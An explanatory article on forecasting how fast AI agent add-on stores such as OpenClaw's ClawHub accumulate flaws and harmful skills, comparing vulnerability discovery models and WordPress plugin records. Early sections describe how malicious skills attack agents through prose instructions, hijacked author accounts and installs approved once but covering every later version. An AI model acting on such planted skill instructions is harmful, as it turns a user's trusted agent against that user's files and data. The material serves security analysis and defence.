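# Forecasting how fast new agent ecosystems accumulate exploits after launch

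## Agent add-on stores and what is being counted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts for a user by reading files, running commands, sending messages and filling in web forms. Most agents accept extensions written by outsiders. An agent platform is the agent software together with those extensions, and a store (also called a registry or marketplace) is the public catalogue from which users install them. Agent platforms multiplied in 2025 and 2026, and security problems accumulated in them, as they had in earlier systems that ran outsiders' code, such as WordPress plugins, the npm registry of JavaScript packages, phone app stores and browser extension stores. Whether anyone could have predicted the pace of that accumulation on the day a platform opened depends heavily on what is counted.

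An add-on is any third-party item that a user installs into a host platform, whether a plugin, package, app, extension, skill or tool server. Agents mostly use skills and tool servers. The tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and tools. The AI company Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024 with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). An MCP server is a program that runs alongside the agent. It gives the model a list of tools it can call, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained. For example, a calendar server might offer "list events" and "create event".

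A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains written instructions. Some skills also include scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and opened it as a standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. A skill is less constrained than an MCP server because the model follows written instructions instead of choosing from defined operations, so anyone who can write instructions can write a skill.

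Researchers have studied OpenClaw far more closely than the other platforms. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and has an add-on store called ClawHub.

### One skill, from upload to action

A hypothetical skill, "invoice-sorter", files PDF invoices into folders. Its author needs a GitHub account old enough to pass ClawHub's upload gate. Apart from that requirement, OpenClaw says, "anyone can upload". One command publishes the skill. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each publication creates a version record that nobody can alter, and a listing page shows the files, the download count and the scan results.

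Three scanners check an uploaded skill, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). VirusTotal pools the verdicts of roughly seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, a pattern-matcher searches for things like exposed passwords, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool, evaluates the skill's instructions. A language model then weighs their output and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

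A user installs invoice-sorter with another command. The agent then loads the skill in stages, as Li and colleagues describe. At startup, it reads only the name and description and adds them to the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. When the user mentions an invoice, the model selects the skill based on its description and opens the full SKILL.md. If that file includes an instruction to run a script, the agent runs it and passes only the output, not the code, to the model.

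*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that OpenClaw treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. Commands that run outside its optional sandbox have full access to the user's files and processes. A user who approves a skill based on a description such as "files PDF invoices" therefore lets it do everything the agent can do. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. The approval also carries over to new sessions and new versions of the skill, so if an attacker takes over the author's account and publishes a version that also steals passwords, the old approval covers it. Some agents confine skills more tightly than others, but the skill standard does not require them to.

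If ClawHub's moderators catch a bad version of an add-on, they can hide it from search and block new installs. This ends its time on the store, the period during which users could install it, but doesn't remove copies already on users' machines.

### Five quantities that move separately

A flaw is an unintended security weakness in honest software. Nobody knows how many flaws a store contains, only how many have been disclosed. An exploit is a working way to abuse a flaw, and a flaw counts as exploited once someone has seen it used in a real attack. A harmful add-on needs no flaw, because its publisher, or someone who took it over, made it to attack its users. Harm done is the resulting loss, such as stolen money, leaked data or days spent cleaning up.

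These quantities can move in opposite directions. In the hypothetical store below, each harmful add-on is installed 20 times a day, and each install costs its victim $50. Attackers also exploit two flaws a quarter, each costing $50,000.

| Quantity | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist at the quarter's end | 1,000 | 900 |
| Flaws disclosed | 20 | 200 |
| Flaws exploited | 2 | 2 |
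| Harmful add-ons published | 50 | 150 |
| Harm done | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |

Between the quarters, the store began paying for bug reports, so researchers disclosed 200 flaws. Developers fixed them all, but new code added another 100. The store also bought a better scanner, which cut the time a harmful add-on stayed available from 30 days to two. Attackers published three times as many harmful add-ons, but installs of them fell from 30,000 to 6,000. Anyone tracking only disclosures would conclude that the store had become ten times more dangerous, even though its users' losses fell by three quarters.

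Real stores add another difficulty because someone has to decide which add-ons are harmful. In a ClawHub snapshot of 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026, Koc and colleagues found that the store's automated review had labelled 25,504 suspicious and only 206 malicious. Either number could be reported as the count of harmful skills, but many in the larger group may do powerful things for legitimate reasons, and the smaller group is incomplete. In a small audit for *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people with security experience judged skills without seeing the scanners' output. The scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills these reviewers thought deserved a closer look, a broader category than malicious skills.

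### Who does the counting

Counts of disclosed flaws usually come from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public register that gives each flaw a number. For example, CVE-2026-28486 is a flaw in how OpenClaw unpacked add-on archives, which let a crafted archive write files outside its own folder. Several hundred organisations, known as numbering authorities, can assign these numbers. They include software makers, security firms and GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Projects also often use GitHub to publish security advisories, which are notices that describe a flaw and the versions it affects. An advisory can exist without a CVE number, so counting advisories and counting CVE numbers can give different totals for the same project. Harmful add-ons are mostly left off the CVE list because the remedy is to remove them rather than patch them.

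A flaw enters these tallies only after someone finds and reports it and someone else accepts the report. The counts therefore depend on finder effort, the human and machine work of looking for flaws, which can change overnight while the code stays the same. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 OpenClaw advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026, and the first 73 came from one coordinated audit. Those 73 weaknesses were reported within a fortnight because OpenClaw had become famous and people had started reading its code, not because they were all new.

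An add-on may have no reported security problems because its code is good or because nobody has read it. On ClawHub the second explanation is often plausible, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

### Totals, rates and the day of launch

The discovery curve plots the running total of disclosed flaws against time since launch. The total falls only if entries are withdrawn, so a rising curve is expected. The useful measure is the curve's slope, the number of new disclosures per week or month, which can drop while the total keeps rising.

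The number of add-ons in a store is different again, because stores lose listings as well as gain them. Xiong and Zhang's snapshots of ClawHub show 33,399 listings in March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, a net gain of about 350 a day up to 22 June and about 130 a day afterwards. Of the listings present on 22 June, 1,601 had gone by 14 July, so at least 4,522 others must have appeared in those three weeks.

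Even the size of ClawHub is uncertain. Koc and colleagues counted 67,478 skills on 31 May, and three weeks later Xiong and Zhang found over 2,000 fewer. Either the store removed skills in bulk or the two teams counted different things. It may no longer be possible to check, because the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline sometime between March and June.

A curve that starts at launch also needs a launch date, which could be the first release of the software, the opening of the store or the arrival of large numbers of people. For OpenClaw, these events span two months. Willison (2026) dates the first commit, the earliest saved version of the code, to 25 November 2025. The store, then spelled ClawdHub, was open by 6 January 2026. That is the date on OpenClaw's guide *ClawdHub* (2026), which describes the store as a free public registry. *ClawHub* (2026), from the aggregator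 site EarlyTerms, dates the creation of the store's code repository to three days earlier. Large numbers of people arrived in the last week of January. The project's GitHub page, still under the name Clawdbot (2026), showed about 31,800 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, around 26 January. Four days later Willison, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, counted more than 114,000.

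The forecast depends on which start date is used. Up to 15 April, the 470 advisories average 3.3 a day since the first commit, 4.7 a day since the store was open and 5.9 a day since 26 January. If a forecaster applies a curve from an older platform, choosing the wrong start date alone could put the forecast off by nearly a factor of two.

The older ecosystems have the same ambiguity, often with a year or more between the host software and its store.

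| Ecosystem | First release of the host | Opening to add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress plugins | May 2003 | May 2004 (version 1.2); central directory later |
| npm | May 2009 (Node.js) | January 2010 |
| Apple App Store | June 2007 (iPhone) | July 2008 |
| Android Market, now Google Play | September 2008 (Android 1.0) | October 2008 |
| Chrome extensions | September 2008 | December 2009 (gallery); December 2010 (Chrome Web Store) |
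| MCP servers | November 2024 | November 2024, with no central store |
| OpenClaw skills | November 2025 | by 6 January 2026 (ClawHub) |

MCP has no store-opening date to use, because users typically installed servers straight from their authors' code repositories.

### Are older stores a fair comparison?

On the day a new agent store opens, a forecaster knows its rules, including who may publish, what review there is, and how updates reach users. The question is whether the forecaster can predict the total numbers of disclosed flaws and harmful add-ons a year later, closely enough to plan by. For flaws, the standard tool is a discovery model, a formula fitted to past counts to predict later ones. These models often include a ceiling, which is the total number of flaws they predict can ever be found. A new store has no past counts to fit, so the forecaster must use data from stores that do.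 Users and insurers ultimately want to know the expected harm, which is the average loss over a period, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

There is a decent case for borrowing from the record of older stores. Most of them let strangers publish with little friction, as ClawHub does, and in all of them users run code they have never read because they trust the store or a popular author. That trust extends to updates. Browsers and phones install new versions automatically, npm can pull in a newer release when a developer reinstalls a project, and OpenClaw records where each add-on came from so that later updates come from the same listing. In all these systems, an attacker who takes over a popular add-on also gains its users. Some agent add-ons are even distributed through the older stores, since many MCP servers are npm packages. Koc and colleagues see a recurring pattern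 of extension stores outgrowing their safeguards, and cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that found weak vetting and changes made after approval.

The same team also gives the main reason for doubt. They call research on malicious packages "necessary context but not a sufficient model", because the dangerous part of a skill may be a paragraph of English. An antivirus engine looks for known bad files, so it has little to match in a written request to upload the contents of a folder. Written instructions also make flaws harder to count. Li and colleagues trace many weaknesses to the skill format itself, which gives an agent no reliable way to tell the author's instructions from text the skill picks up while running. A researcher could count that as a single design flaw or as a flaw in every skill that reads outside text, and the totals would differ by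 thousands.

Agent add-ons are reasonably comparable to npm packages and WordPress plugins in how broad their permissions are, although broad permissions are the difference people mention most. Xiong and Zhang's pattern-matching found signs of shell commands in 58% of readable ClawHub skills and signs of network access in 57%, counting any web address as a sign. An npm package can run code with all the rights of the developer who installs it, and a WordPress plugin can generally do anything the site can. Phone apps and browser extensions work under tighter limits, so they are poor comparisons on this point.

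Agent add-on stores have also grown faster than older stores. *Agent Skills* (2026) tracked another catalogue, skills.sh, from 2,179 skills on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February, with 8,857 added in a single day. Reviewers, scanners and bug-hunters had weeks to organise, compared with years for the older stores.

The one earlier agent store with a similar purpose, for OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, offers little help with forecasting. The plugins, launched in 2023, went through mandatory review and ran on their providers' servers instead of the user's machine. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

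Of these differences, speed is the easiest to correct for. A forecaster can plot an older store's record against listings or installs instead of days, and see whether the agent stores then fall on the same line. A forecaster can't make a similar correction for attacks whose payload is instructions written in prose, because none of the older stores has a long record of them.

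## How models of flaw discovery work and how well they predict

Every discovery model gives y, the number of flaws disclosed by time t after a product's release, and the models differ in the curve they assume. Most of the curves come from reliability engineering, where testers had long used them to judge when a program had few enough bugs left to ship. Researchers adapted them to security for single products, usually one release of an operating system or a browser, whereas the contents of an agent ecosystem's store keep growing.

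### The formulas and what they assume

In this table, every letter except y and t is a constant that the analyst estimates from past counts.

| Model | Running total of flaws, y | Discovery rate over time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | at + b | constant | none |
| Anderson's thermodynamic | (k/γ) ln t + C | falls in proportion to 1/t | none |
| Rescorla's quadratic | at²/2 + bt | changes by a fixed amount each month | none |
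| Rescorla's exponential | N(1 − e^(−λt)) | highest at release, then falls by a fixed percentage | N |
| Logarithmic | β₀ ln(1 + β₁t) | highest at release, then falls ever more slowly | none |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | B / (1 + BCe^(−ABt)) | rises, peaks, falls | B |
| Weibull | M(1 − e^(−(t/β)^α)) | rises, peaks, falls (if α is above 1) | M |

The straight line has no theory behind it. Finders simply report the same number of flaws every month, however many are left.

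Ross Anderson's thermodynamic model, derived from software testing, assumes that whoever finds a flaw removes it and that repairs add no new ones. The discovery rate is k/(γt), where k is a constant, t is the time since release, and γ accounts for ordinary users exposing fewer failures than professional testers. The model therefore predicts as many discoveries between days 10 and 100 as between days 100 and 1,000. *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (Alhazmi and Malaiya, 2005) points out that the formula is undefined at release (t = 0).

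In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla tried two trends for the number of flaws found each month. In one, this monthly rate rises or falls along a straight line, which makes the total quadratic. Alhazmi and Malaiya call this model linear, after its rate. If the rate is rising, the total grows faster and faster without limit. If the rate is falling, it eventually drops below zero and the total would have to shrink, which is impossible for a running count, so the formula can describe only a limited stretch of a product's life.

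Rescorla's exponential model assumes that a product has N flaws on release day and that each remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. The discovery rate is therefore proportional to the number of flaws remaining, and it halves at regular intervals. With N = 100 and a half-life of one year, finders disclose 50 flaws in the first year, 25 in the second and 12 or 13 in the third. The logarithmic model, which the engineers Musa and Okumoto devised for ordinary software failures, also starts fast and slows down, but its predicted total never levels off. The two curves can look much the same over short periods.

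### The logistic curve

Under the exponential model, finders do their fastest work on release day. Alhazmi and Malaiya thought this unrealistic for an operating system, which has few users at first and attracts little attention. Attention grows as the system spreads, peaks, and drops away when a newer version arrives. Their equation for this is

dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

The left side is the discovery rate. On the right, y is the number of flaws found so far, B is the total number to be found, B − y is the number remaining, and A sets the overall speed. The equation contains no measurement of users or finders, so it uses y as a proxy for the attention of both.

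The S-shape follows from the two factors. Early on, y is tiny compared with B, so B − y is roughly B and the rate is roughly ABy. A total that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so the curve bends upwards. Late on, few flaws remain and the rate falls towards zero. Differentiating the equation once more locates the change from one regime to the other:

d²y/dt² = A(B − 2y) × dy/dt

Since dy/dt is positive, the curve bends upwards while y is below B/2 and downwards once y is above it. The discovery rate reaches its maximum, AB²/4, at y = B/2.

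The curve itself comes from looking at the ratio of found to unfound flaws, y/(B − y). According to the equation, the logarithm of that ratio rises at the constant rate AB, so the ratio grows exponentially. Solving for y gives

y = B / (1 + (B/y(0) − 1)e^(−ABt))

where y(0) is the number of flaws known at the start. (The constant C in the table equals 1/y(0) − 1/B.) If y(0) is zero, the curve stays at zero for ever, so nobody can start a logistic forecast until someone has found something.

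### Two ceilings that look alike

Suppose two platforms each begin with 10 known flaws and the same early growth rate, AB = 0.05 a day. One has a ceiling of 600 flaws and the other 3,000.

| Day | Flaws disclosed, ceiling 600 | Flaws disclosed, ceiling 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 42 | 44 |
| 60 | 152 | 189 |
| 90 | 362 | 694 |
| 120 | 523 | 1,723 |
| 180 | 596 | 2,893 |

After a month, the two curves' totals differ by two. If flaws are found independently of one another, chance alone will shift a count of about 33 new flaws by about six in either direction, which is three times that difference. Five months later, one total is almost five times the other.

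This happens because, for a given growth rate AB, the ceiling B affects the discovery rate ABy(1 − y/B) only through the factor 1 − y/B. On day 30 that factor is 0.93 for the smaller ceiling and 0.99 for the larger one. Early data therefore give a good estimate of AB but almost no information about B.

The columns differ clearly by day 60 only because the example uses the same AB for both platforms, whereas a real analyst would have to estimate it. If the platform with a ceiling of 600 had a slightly higher AB of 0.055, its totals would be 49 on day 30 and 189 on day 60, compared with 44 and 189 for the platform with a ceiling of 3,000. Even with two months of data, an analyst could not reliably tell these two apart. The ceiling becomes clear only as the curve approaches its steepest point, when half of all the flaws are already public. In the original example, the curve reaches that point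 on day 82 for the smaller ceiling and day 114 for the larger.

To estimate the ceiling without relying on the counts, Alhazmi and Malaiya suggest starting from the size of the program and the typical number of flaws per thousand lines in similar software. In the three operating systems they studied, the density of known flaws ranged from 2.2 to 6.9 per million lines, a factor of three. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) found a much wider range within a single security-focused system, OpenBSD. The code added or altered in each version had between 0 and 33 reported flaws per million lines, and the amount of new code had no significant correlation with the number of flaws in it. They compared only a handful of versions, so they could have missed a weak relationship. Still, an estimate based on program size may be wrong by a factor of three or more, which is too imprecise to show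 whether a new platform will stop at 600 flaws or 3,000.

### Why a close fit proves little

Alhazmi and Malaiya compared the models on past records. Windows 95 was nearly out of use by then, and its 50 known flaws followed a clear S-curve, which the logistic model fitted well. Windows XP was near the peak of its popularity, and its 88 known flaws lay almost on a straight line. The exponential, quadratic and logarithmic models all fitted that line well, even though the exponential levels off, the logarithmic keeps rising and the quadratic can speed up without limit. An analyst in 2005 could have used the XP record to support any of these forecasts. The Windows 95 record did distinguish between the models, but little was left to forecast by then.

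Running totals are also easy to fit. They almost never fall, and each month's figure includes all the earlier ones, so many smooth rising curves will pass close to them. Because the analyst tunes the constants after seeing the data, a formula with three constants can follow a gentle bend in past totals even if the underlying process doesn't resemble the formula. A fairer test is to fit the curve to data up to some date and compare its predictions with later counts.

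### The browser test

*A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) ran that kind of test on 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. It covered the seven formulas in the table above and an eighth, another S-shaped curve built from a folded bell curve. Before then, researchers had mostly tested their own models, and had fitted each one to the whole record at once.

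Researchers testing models of flaw discovery first had to decide what to count as a flaw. One memory flaw in Firefox 13 appeared as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers built 96 data sets from different combinations of these sources rather than choose one definition. They also counted flaws separately for each release, because 30% or more of the code could change from one Firefox version to the next. Combining the data for Firefox 1.0 and 1.5 produced a trend that neither version showed by itself.

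Nguyen and Massacci refitted every model monthly, starting with the sixth month after release, which gave 32,504 curves. They used a chi-square test, which adds up the scaled squared gaps between a curve and the recorded data, to classify each fit as good, inconclusive or failed. A model's score was the share of its fits that were good, with each inconclusive fit counted as half. Of the logistic model's 3,895 fits, 1,526 were good and 1,463 were inconclusive, for a score of 0.58, above the pass mark of 0.5. They dropped Anderson's model and the quadratic model before testing prediction because both fit so badly.

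To test prediction, the researchers fitted each remaining formula to the data up to a given month, then compared that curve with the record up to 3, 6, 12 or 24 months later. With 6 to 12 months of data, the straight line predicted best at every span up to a year. It passed at three and six months. At a year, its score was statistically no different from the pass mark, and every other formula fell below the mark. Once a browser release was more than a year old, the logistic curve predicted best, and after two years of data all the S-shaped curves could predict a further year acceptably. No formula passed at 24 months.

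The scoring was lenient. Each comparison covered the whole record from the first month, including the months the analyst had used to fit the curve. For a one-year forecast made after one year, half the data in the final comparison had therefore been used for fitting. A curve also passed if the test found no strong disagreement, which is easy to achieve when the counts are small. A curve that barely passes under these rules is a poor basis for planning a year ahead.

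Nguyen and Massacci conclude that discovery in young software is linear. The two-ceiling example suggests a more modest reading, that the early months contain too little information to show how the curve will bend, and a line does well because it has fewer constants that could be wrong. Either way, their analyst always had at least six months of counts, and without counts an analyst can't estimate even the slope of a line.

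### The quiet period after release

Early counts can also mislead because finders need time to learn a product. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) compared the wait from a release to its first disclosed flaw with the wait from the first flaw to the second. They covered 700 releases of 38 popular software packages and counted only flaws with a demonstrated practical exploit. The median first wait was 110 days. The first wait was longer than the second in 431 releases (62%), and the median ratio of the first to the second was 1.54.

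If flaws arrived at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be the longer of the two half the time. The excess over half is therefore moderate, and the 700 releases are not independent, since versions of the same product share many of their flaws. The result also depends on whether to count first flaws that were already public when the new version shipped, which make up about a fifth of the total. Including them lowers the median wait to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the typical release is no longer quieter at first than it is later.

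Clark and colleagues attribute the delay to unfamiliarity. This explanation has some support, because 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, where they had gone unnoticed, sometimes for years. If the first discoveries were simply the easiest ones, most should be new mistakes in new code, because people would have found the easy old ones earlier. Products built largely on old code also had shorter quiet periods relative to what followed, as one would expect if finders were already familiar with the code.

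An analyst who extrapolates linearly from a quiet first quarter will therefore forecast too few flaws. But Alhazmi and Malaiya expected the slow start to shrink or vanish when publicity brings users quickly. OpenClaw looks like such a case, with 73 flaws reported within two weeks of becoming famous. The length of the quiet period is therefore hard to forecast, because it depends on how famous the product becomes, which is hard to know on launch day.

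### Whether flaws run out

The ceiling of a discovery curve reflects the total number of real flaws only if the curve flattens because finders are running out of flaws. It can also flatten because people lose interest, and the published totals look the same in both cases.

Rescorla doubted that finders were noticeably depleting the supply of flaws. He studied four operating systems, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, with between 39 and 111 flaws each. Neither a straight-line trend in the discovery rate nor an exponential decline was statistically significant for any of them, and the exponential calculation failed altogether for Windows NT. Rescorla concluded that a constant discovery rate was still possible, but this doesn't show that the rate was constant. Three of the four straight-line trends pointed downwards, and with so few flaws per system, only a steep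 decline would have been detectable.

When Rescorla pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, the discovery rate did decline, with a half-life of about two and a half years. He considered this a best case because the method overstated depletion. For example, the study covered only a few years, so recently released programs had no chance to contribute old flaws. The fitted curve leveled off at 1,521 flaws, only 130 more than had already been found.

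The dispute affects whether researchers should look for flaws and publish them. If the supply of flaws is very large, attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaw that a well-meaning researcher publishes. Publishing it lets them exploit it before everyone has installed the fix, and hardly reduces the number of flaws they can still discover. On that reasoning, Rescorla found little evidence that routinely hunting for flaws was worthwhile.

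Ozment and Schechter answered with better data on one system, OpenBSD. The database Rescorla had used often failed to show when a flaw first entered the code, so they traced each OpenBSD flaw back through the project's saved history. They separated the flaws already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998, from those that arrived later, because flaws in new code can hide a decline in the old ones. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in version 2.3.

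Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability models, and only the logarithmic one passed their tests of both fit and prediction. The prediction test looked just one flaw ahead. According to that model, the average time between reports of original flaws rose from 20 days at the start of the period to 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, but this percentage is hard to interpret because a logarithmic curve has no ceiling.

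The two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rescorla's best case was a half-life of about two and a half years, and Ozment and Schechter found that half of the original flaws reported during their study took more than 2.6 years to surface. Their calculation leaves out undiscovered flaws, so the true figure must be higher. With a half-life of two and a half years, the discovery rate would fall by about a quarter in a year. Depletion therefore matters less to a forecast one year after launch than a change in how many people are looking for flaws.

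Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking for flaws. They note that flaw reports don't record the time or skill behind them, so some of the decline could reflect people moving on to other targets. They also counted some bundles of related flaws as one, which may have exaggerated the decline.

Later data support the same conclusion but have the same gap. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They conclude that both products became more secure, although the developers did not necessarily write safer new code. Of the 263 OpenBSD flaws they collected, 114 were found after the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, or about 8 a year, down from about 20 a year before. Their measure of the flaws still hidden at a given date is less convincing because it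 counts flaws found after that date. It therefore tends to fall towards the end of any study, when the later discoveries haven't happened yet.

Old code can still contain flaws even when fewer are being reported. *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026), a post on the blog ai × security, describes an almost 30-year-old bug in OpenBSD's file-transfer server. The post's author found it while searching with an AI coding tool. The bug is older than the version from which Ozment and Schechter began counting.

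### Adding effort to the formula

If attention drives the flaw counts, a model should do better when it includes attention directly. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and found that the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This suggests a connection between attention and flaw counts, but it doesn't show which caused which, since more flaws also need more people to fix them.

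For *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (2022), Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues attacked Juice Shop, an imitation online shop built with deliberate flaws for training. They used two testing programs and manual inspection, recording the seconds spent on each as they worked, and found 43 flaws over eight sessions of about five hours each.

Their models give every flaw a chance of discovery in each session:

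p(i) = [1 − (1 − h(i))^g(i)] × the product of (1 − h(k))^g(k) over all earlier sessions k

Here h(i) is the baseline chance that a flaw still hidden before session i is found in that session. The exponent g(i) adjusts that chance for effort and equals e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃), where the x's are the seconds spent on the three activities and the β's measure how productive each one is. The bracket is therefore the chance of finding a still-hidden flaw in session i, and the product is the chance that the flaw was not found in any earlier session. Summing p(i) over the sessions and multiplying by a ceiling gives the expected running total of flaws found.

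Sorrentino and colleagues fitted eight versions of this model, each with a different formula for h, to the first seven sessions and used them to predict the total after the eighth. The ordinary logistic missed the true total of 43 by about 2.4 flaws. Seven of the eight effort models came closer, the best to within 0.3. When the team fitted the logistic using total seconds of testing instead of calendar time, its error fell to 1.3 flaws, and only three of the effort models beat that. Much of the gain therefore came from measuring time by the amount of testing, which doesn't require knowing which tool did it.

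The experiment is too small to provide strong evidence. It tested one prediction, for a session that yielded three flaws, and the best models used five or six adjustable constants to fit seven data points. The effort figures for manual inspection also depended on the outcome they were supposed to predict, because the researchers timed themselves repeating the route to a flaw they had already found.

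These researchers knew how much testing the eighth session contained when they calculated their prediction for it. Even with a larger experiment to draw on, someone forecasting disclosures on a new agent platform would first have to forecast how many people will search it for flaws over the coming year, and how much of the searching machines will do.

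## WordPress plugins: how growth and paid bug-hunting shape the count

WordPress, which runs about two-fifths of the world's websites, has accepted outside plugins since 2004. Its record of disclosed flaws ranges from years when hardly anyone was searching for them to years when companies paid hundreds of people to search. The discovery models describe single products, so a forecast for the whole plugin store has to add up the curves for many plugins.

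### Adding up the curves

Let F(u) be the average number of flaws that finders have disclosed in a plugin by the time it is u years old, and let a(s) be the number of plugins arriving per year at time s. At time t, a plugin that arrived at time s is t − s years old. The running total for the whole store is therefore

Y(t) = ∫ a(s) F(t − s) ds, with s running from 0 to t

*F* can be any discovery curve, including one that levels off at a ceiling of *N* flaws per plugin. If plugins arrive at a steady rate of *a* per year, the store's disclosure rate settles at *aN* per year and its total grows linearly. If arrivals grow by a fixed percentage each year, the disclosure rate eventually grows by the same percentage. The store's total levels off only if arrivals fall to zero.

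In the example below, finders disclose 20 flaws per 100 plugins in the plugins' first year, 10 in their second, 5 in their third and none after that.

| Year | Steady: plugins added | Flaws that year | Total flaws | Doubling: plugins added | Flaws that year | Total flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 35 | 85 | 400 | 105 | 175 |
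| 4 | 100 | 35 | 120 | 800 | 210 | 385 |
| 5 | 100 | 35 | 155 | 1,600 | 420 | 805 |
| 6 | 100 | 35 | 190 | 3,200 | 840 | 1,645 |

Finders disclose no new flaws in a plugin after its third year, but new plugins keep both stores' totals from slowing down. If the steady store stopped accepting plugins after year 6, finders would disclose 15 flaws in year 7 and 5 in year 8, and the total would then stay at 210.

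Disclosures can follow much the same curve when people search harder for flaws as when more new plugins arrive each year. If a store adds 100 plugins every year but the number of people searching it doubles annually, disclosures can also double annually until the searchers start running out of flaws to find. Telling the two causes apart requires separate evidence about the number of plugins and the amount of searching.

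### Two decades of counts

The longest series comes from WPVulnerability, a free database that combines several public sources. The table takes the database's yearly figures from *WordPress vulnerabilities in 2026* (2026), by its publisher, Javier Casares. It also lists the totals from the annual reports of Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress sites. "Core" is WordPress itself, without add-ons.

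| Year | Plugins | Core | Total, including themes | Patchstack's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2010 | 127 | 223 | 367 | |
| 2011 | 227 | 30 | 280 | |
| 2012 | 370 | 48 | 473 | |
| 2013 | 382 | 35 | 541 | |
| 2014 | 856 | 46 | 1,198 | |
| 2015 | 1,512 | 30 | 1,692 | |
| 2016 | 822 | 40 | 889 | |
| 2017 | 677 | 101 | 791 | |
| 2018 | 433 | 46 | 493 | |
| 2019 | 909 | 50 | 1,029 | |
| 2020 | 812 | 53 | 1,022 | nearly 600 |
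| 2021 | 2,172 | 24 | 2,360 | 1,382 |
| 2022 | 5,193 | 49 | 5,585 | 4,528 |
| 2023 | 6,968 | 25 | 7,207 | 5,948 |
| 2024 | 8,485 | 14 | 8,839 | 7,966 |
| 2025 | 10,519 | 18 | 11,485 | 11,334 |
| 2026, to 21 November | 10,925 | 84 | 12,120 | |

The database has one plugin flaw for 2004 and 2005 combined, the first two calendar years of the plugin system. From 2008 to 2010 the count held at 30 to 40 a year, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have underestimated the 2015 count of 1,512 by a factor of about 50. The true early numbers were probably higher, because early record-keeping was poor and 3,342 records have no date, but a forecaster at the time would have had no better data.

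A simple forecasting rule is to assume that the count will grow by the same percentage as it did the year before. Applied to the totals above, the rule comes within 6% for 2022, 2024 and 2025. For 2026 it gives about 14,900, and at the start of December the year was on course for about 14,200. But the rule misses by more than 40% in every year from 2016 to 2023 except 2022. It gives about 2,400 flaws for 2016, when the count fell to 889, and about 1,000 for 2021, when the count more than doubled. The recent forecasts may have been accurate only because nothing has disturbed the trend for a while.

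Growth within a year is uneven too. Patchstack's *2025 mid-year WordPress vulnerability report* (2025) counted 6,700 flaws in six months. Doubling that would have given 13,400 for the year, 18% more than the final figure.

Counts for past periods also change. On 1 December 2026, ten days after Casares's snapshot, WPVulnerability's *How dangerous are WordPress vulnerabilities?* (2026) put the year's total at 12,986. October's count had risen from 1,908 flaws to 2,193, making it the busiest month on record, while the total for January to September had fallen by 228 and the total for 2025 by 155. The counts changed because sources had published old advisories late and added missing dates.

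### Which count to believe

Patchstack's totals match its own reports, but two of its growth rates don't match the totals. *State of WordPress Security In 2022* (2023) describes the rise from 1,382 flaws to 4,528 as "328% more", but the new figure is 3.28 times the old one, an increase of 228%. *State of WordPress Security in 2024* (2024) gives the growth from 2022 to 2023 as 24%, but the published totals imply 31%. Patchstack may have revised its 2022 total upwards between the two reports.

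The choice of database affects the count more than these slips do. *The WordPress Ecosystem is Becoming More Secure* (2023), from Wordfence, Patchstack's main rival and a seller of firewalls for WordPress sites, put the 2022 total at 2,370 flaws. That was about half of Patchstack's total and well under half of WPVulnerability's. Wordfence's *The World's Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025) put its 2024 total at 8,233, and by then the three databases were within 11% of one another. From 2022 to 2024, the number of flaws grew by 58% in WPVulnerability, 76% in Patchstack and 247% in Wordfence. Most of the difference in growth must come from changes in how the databases were compiled, since all three cover the same plugins.

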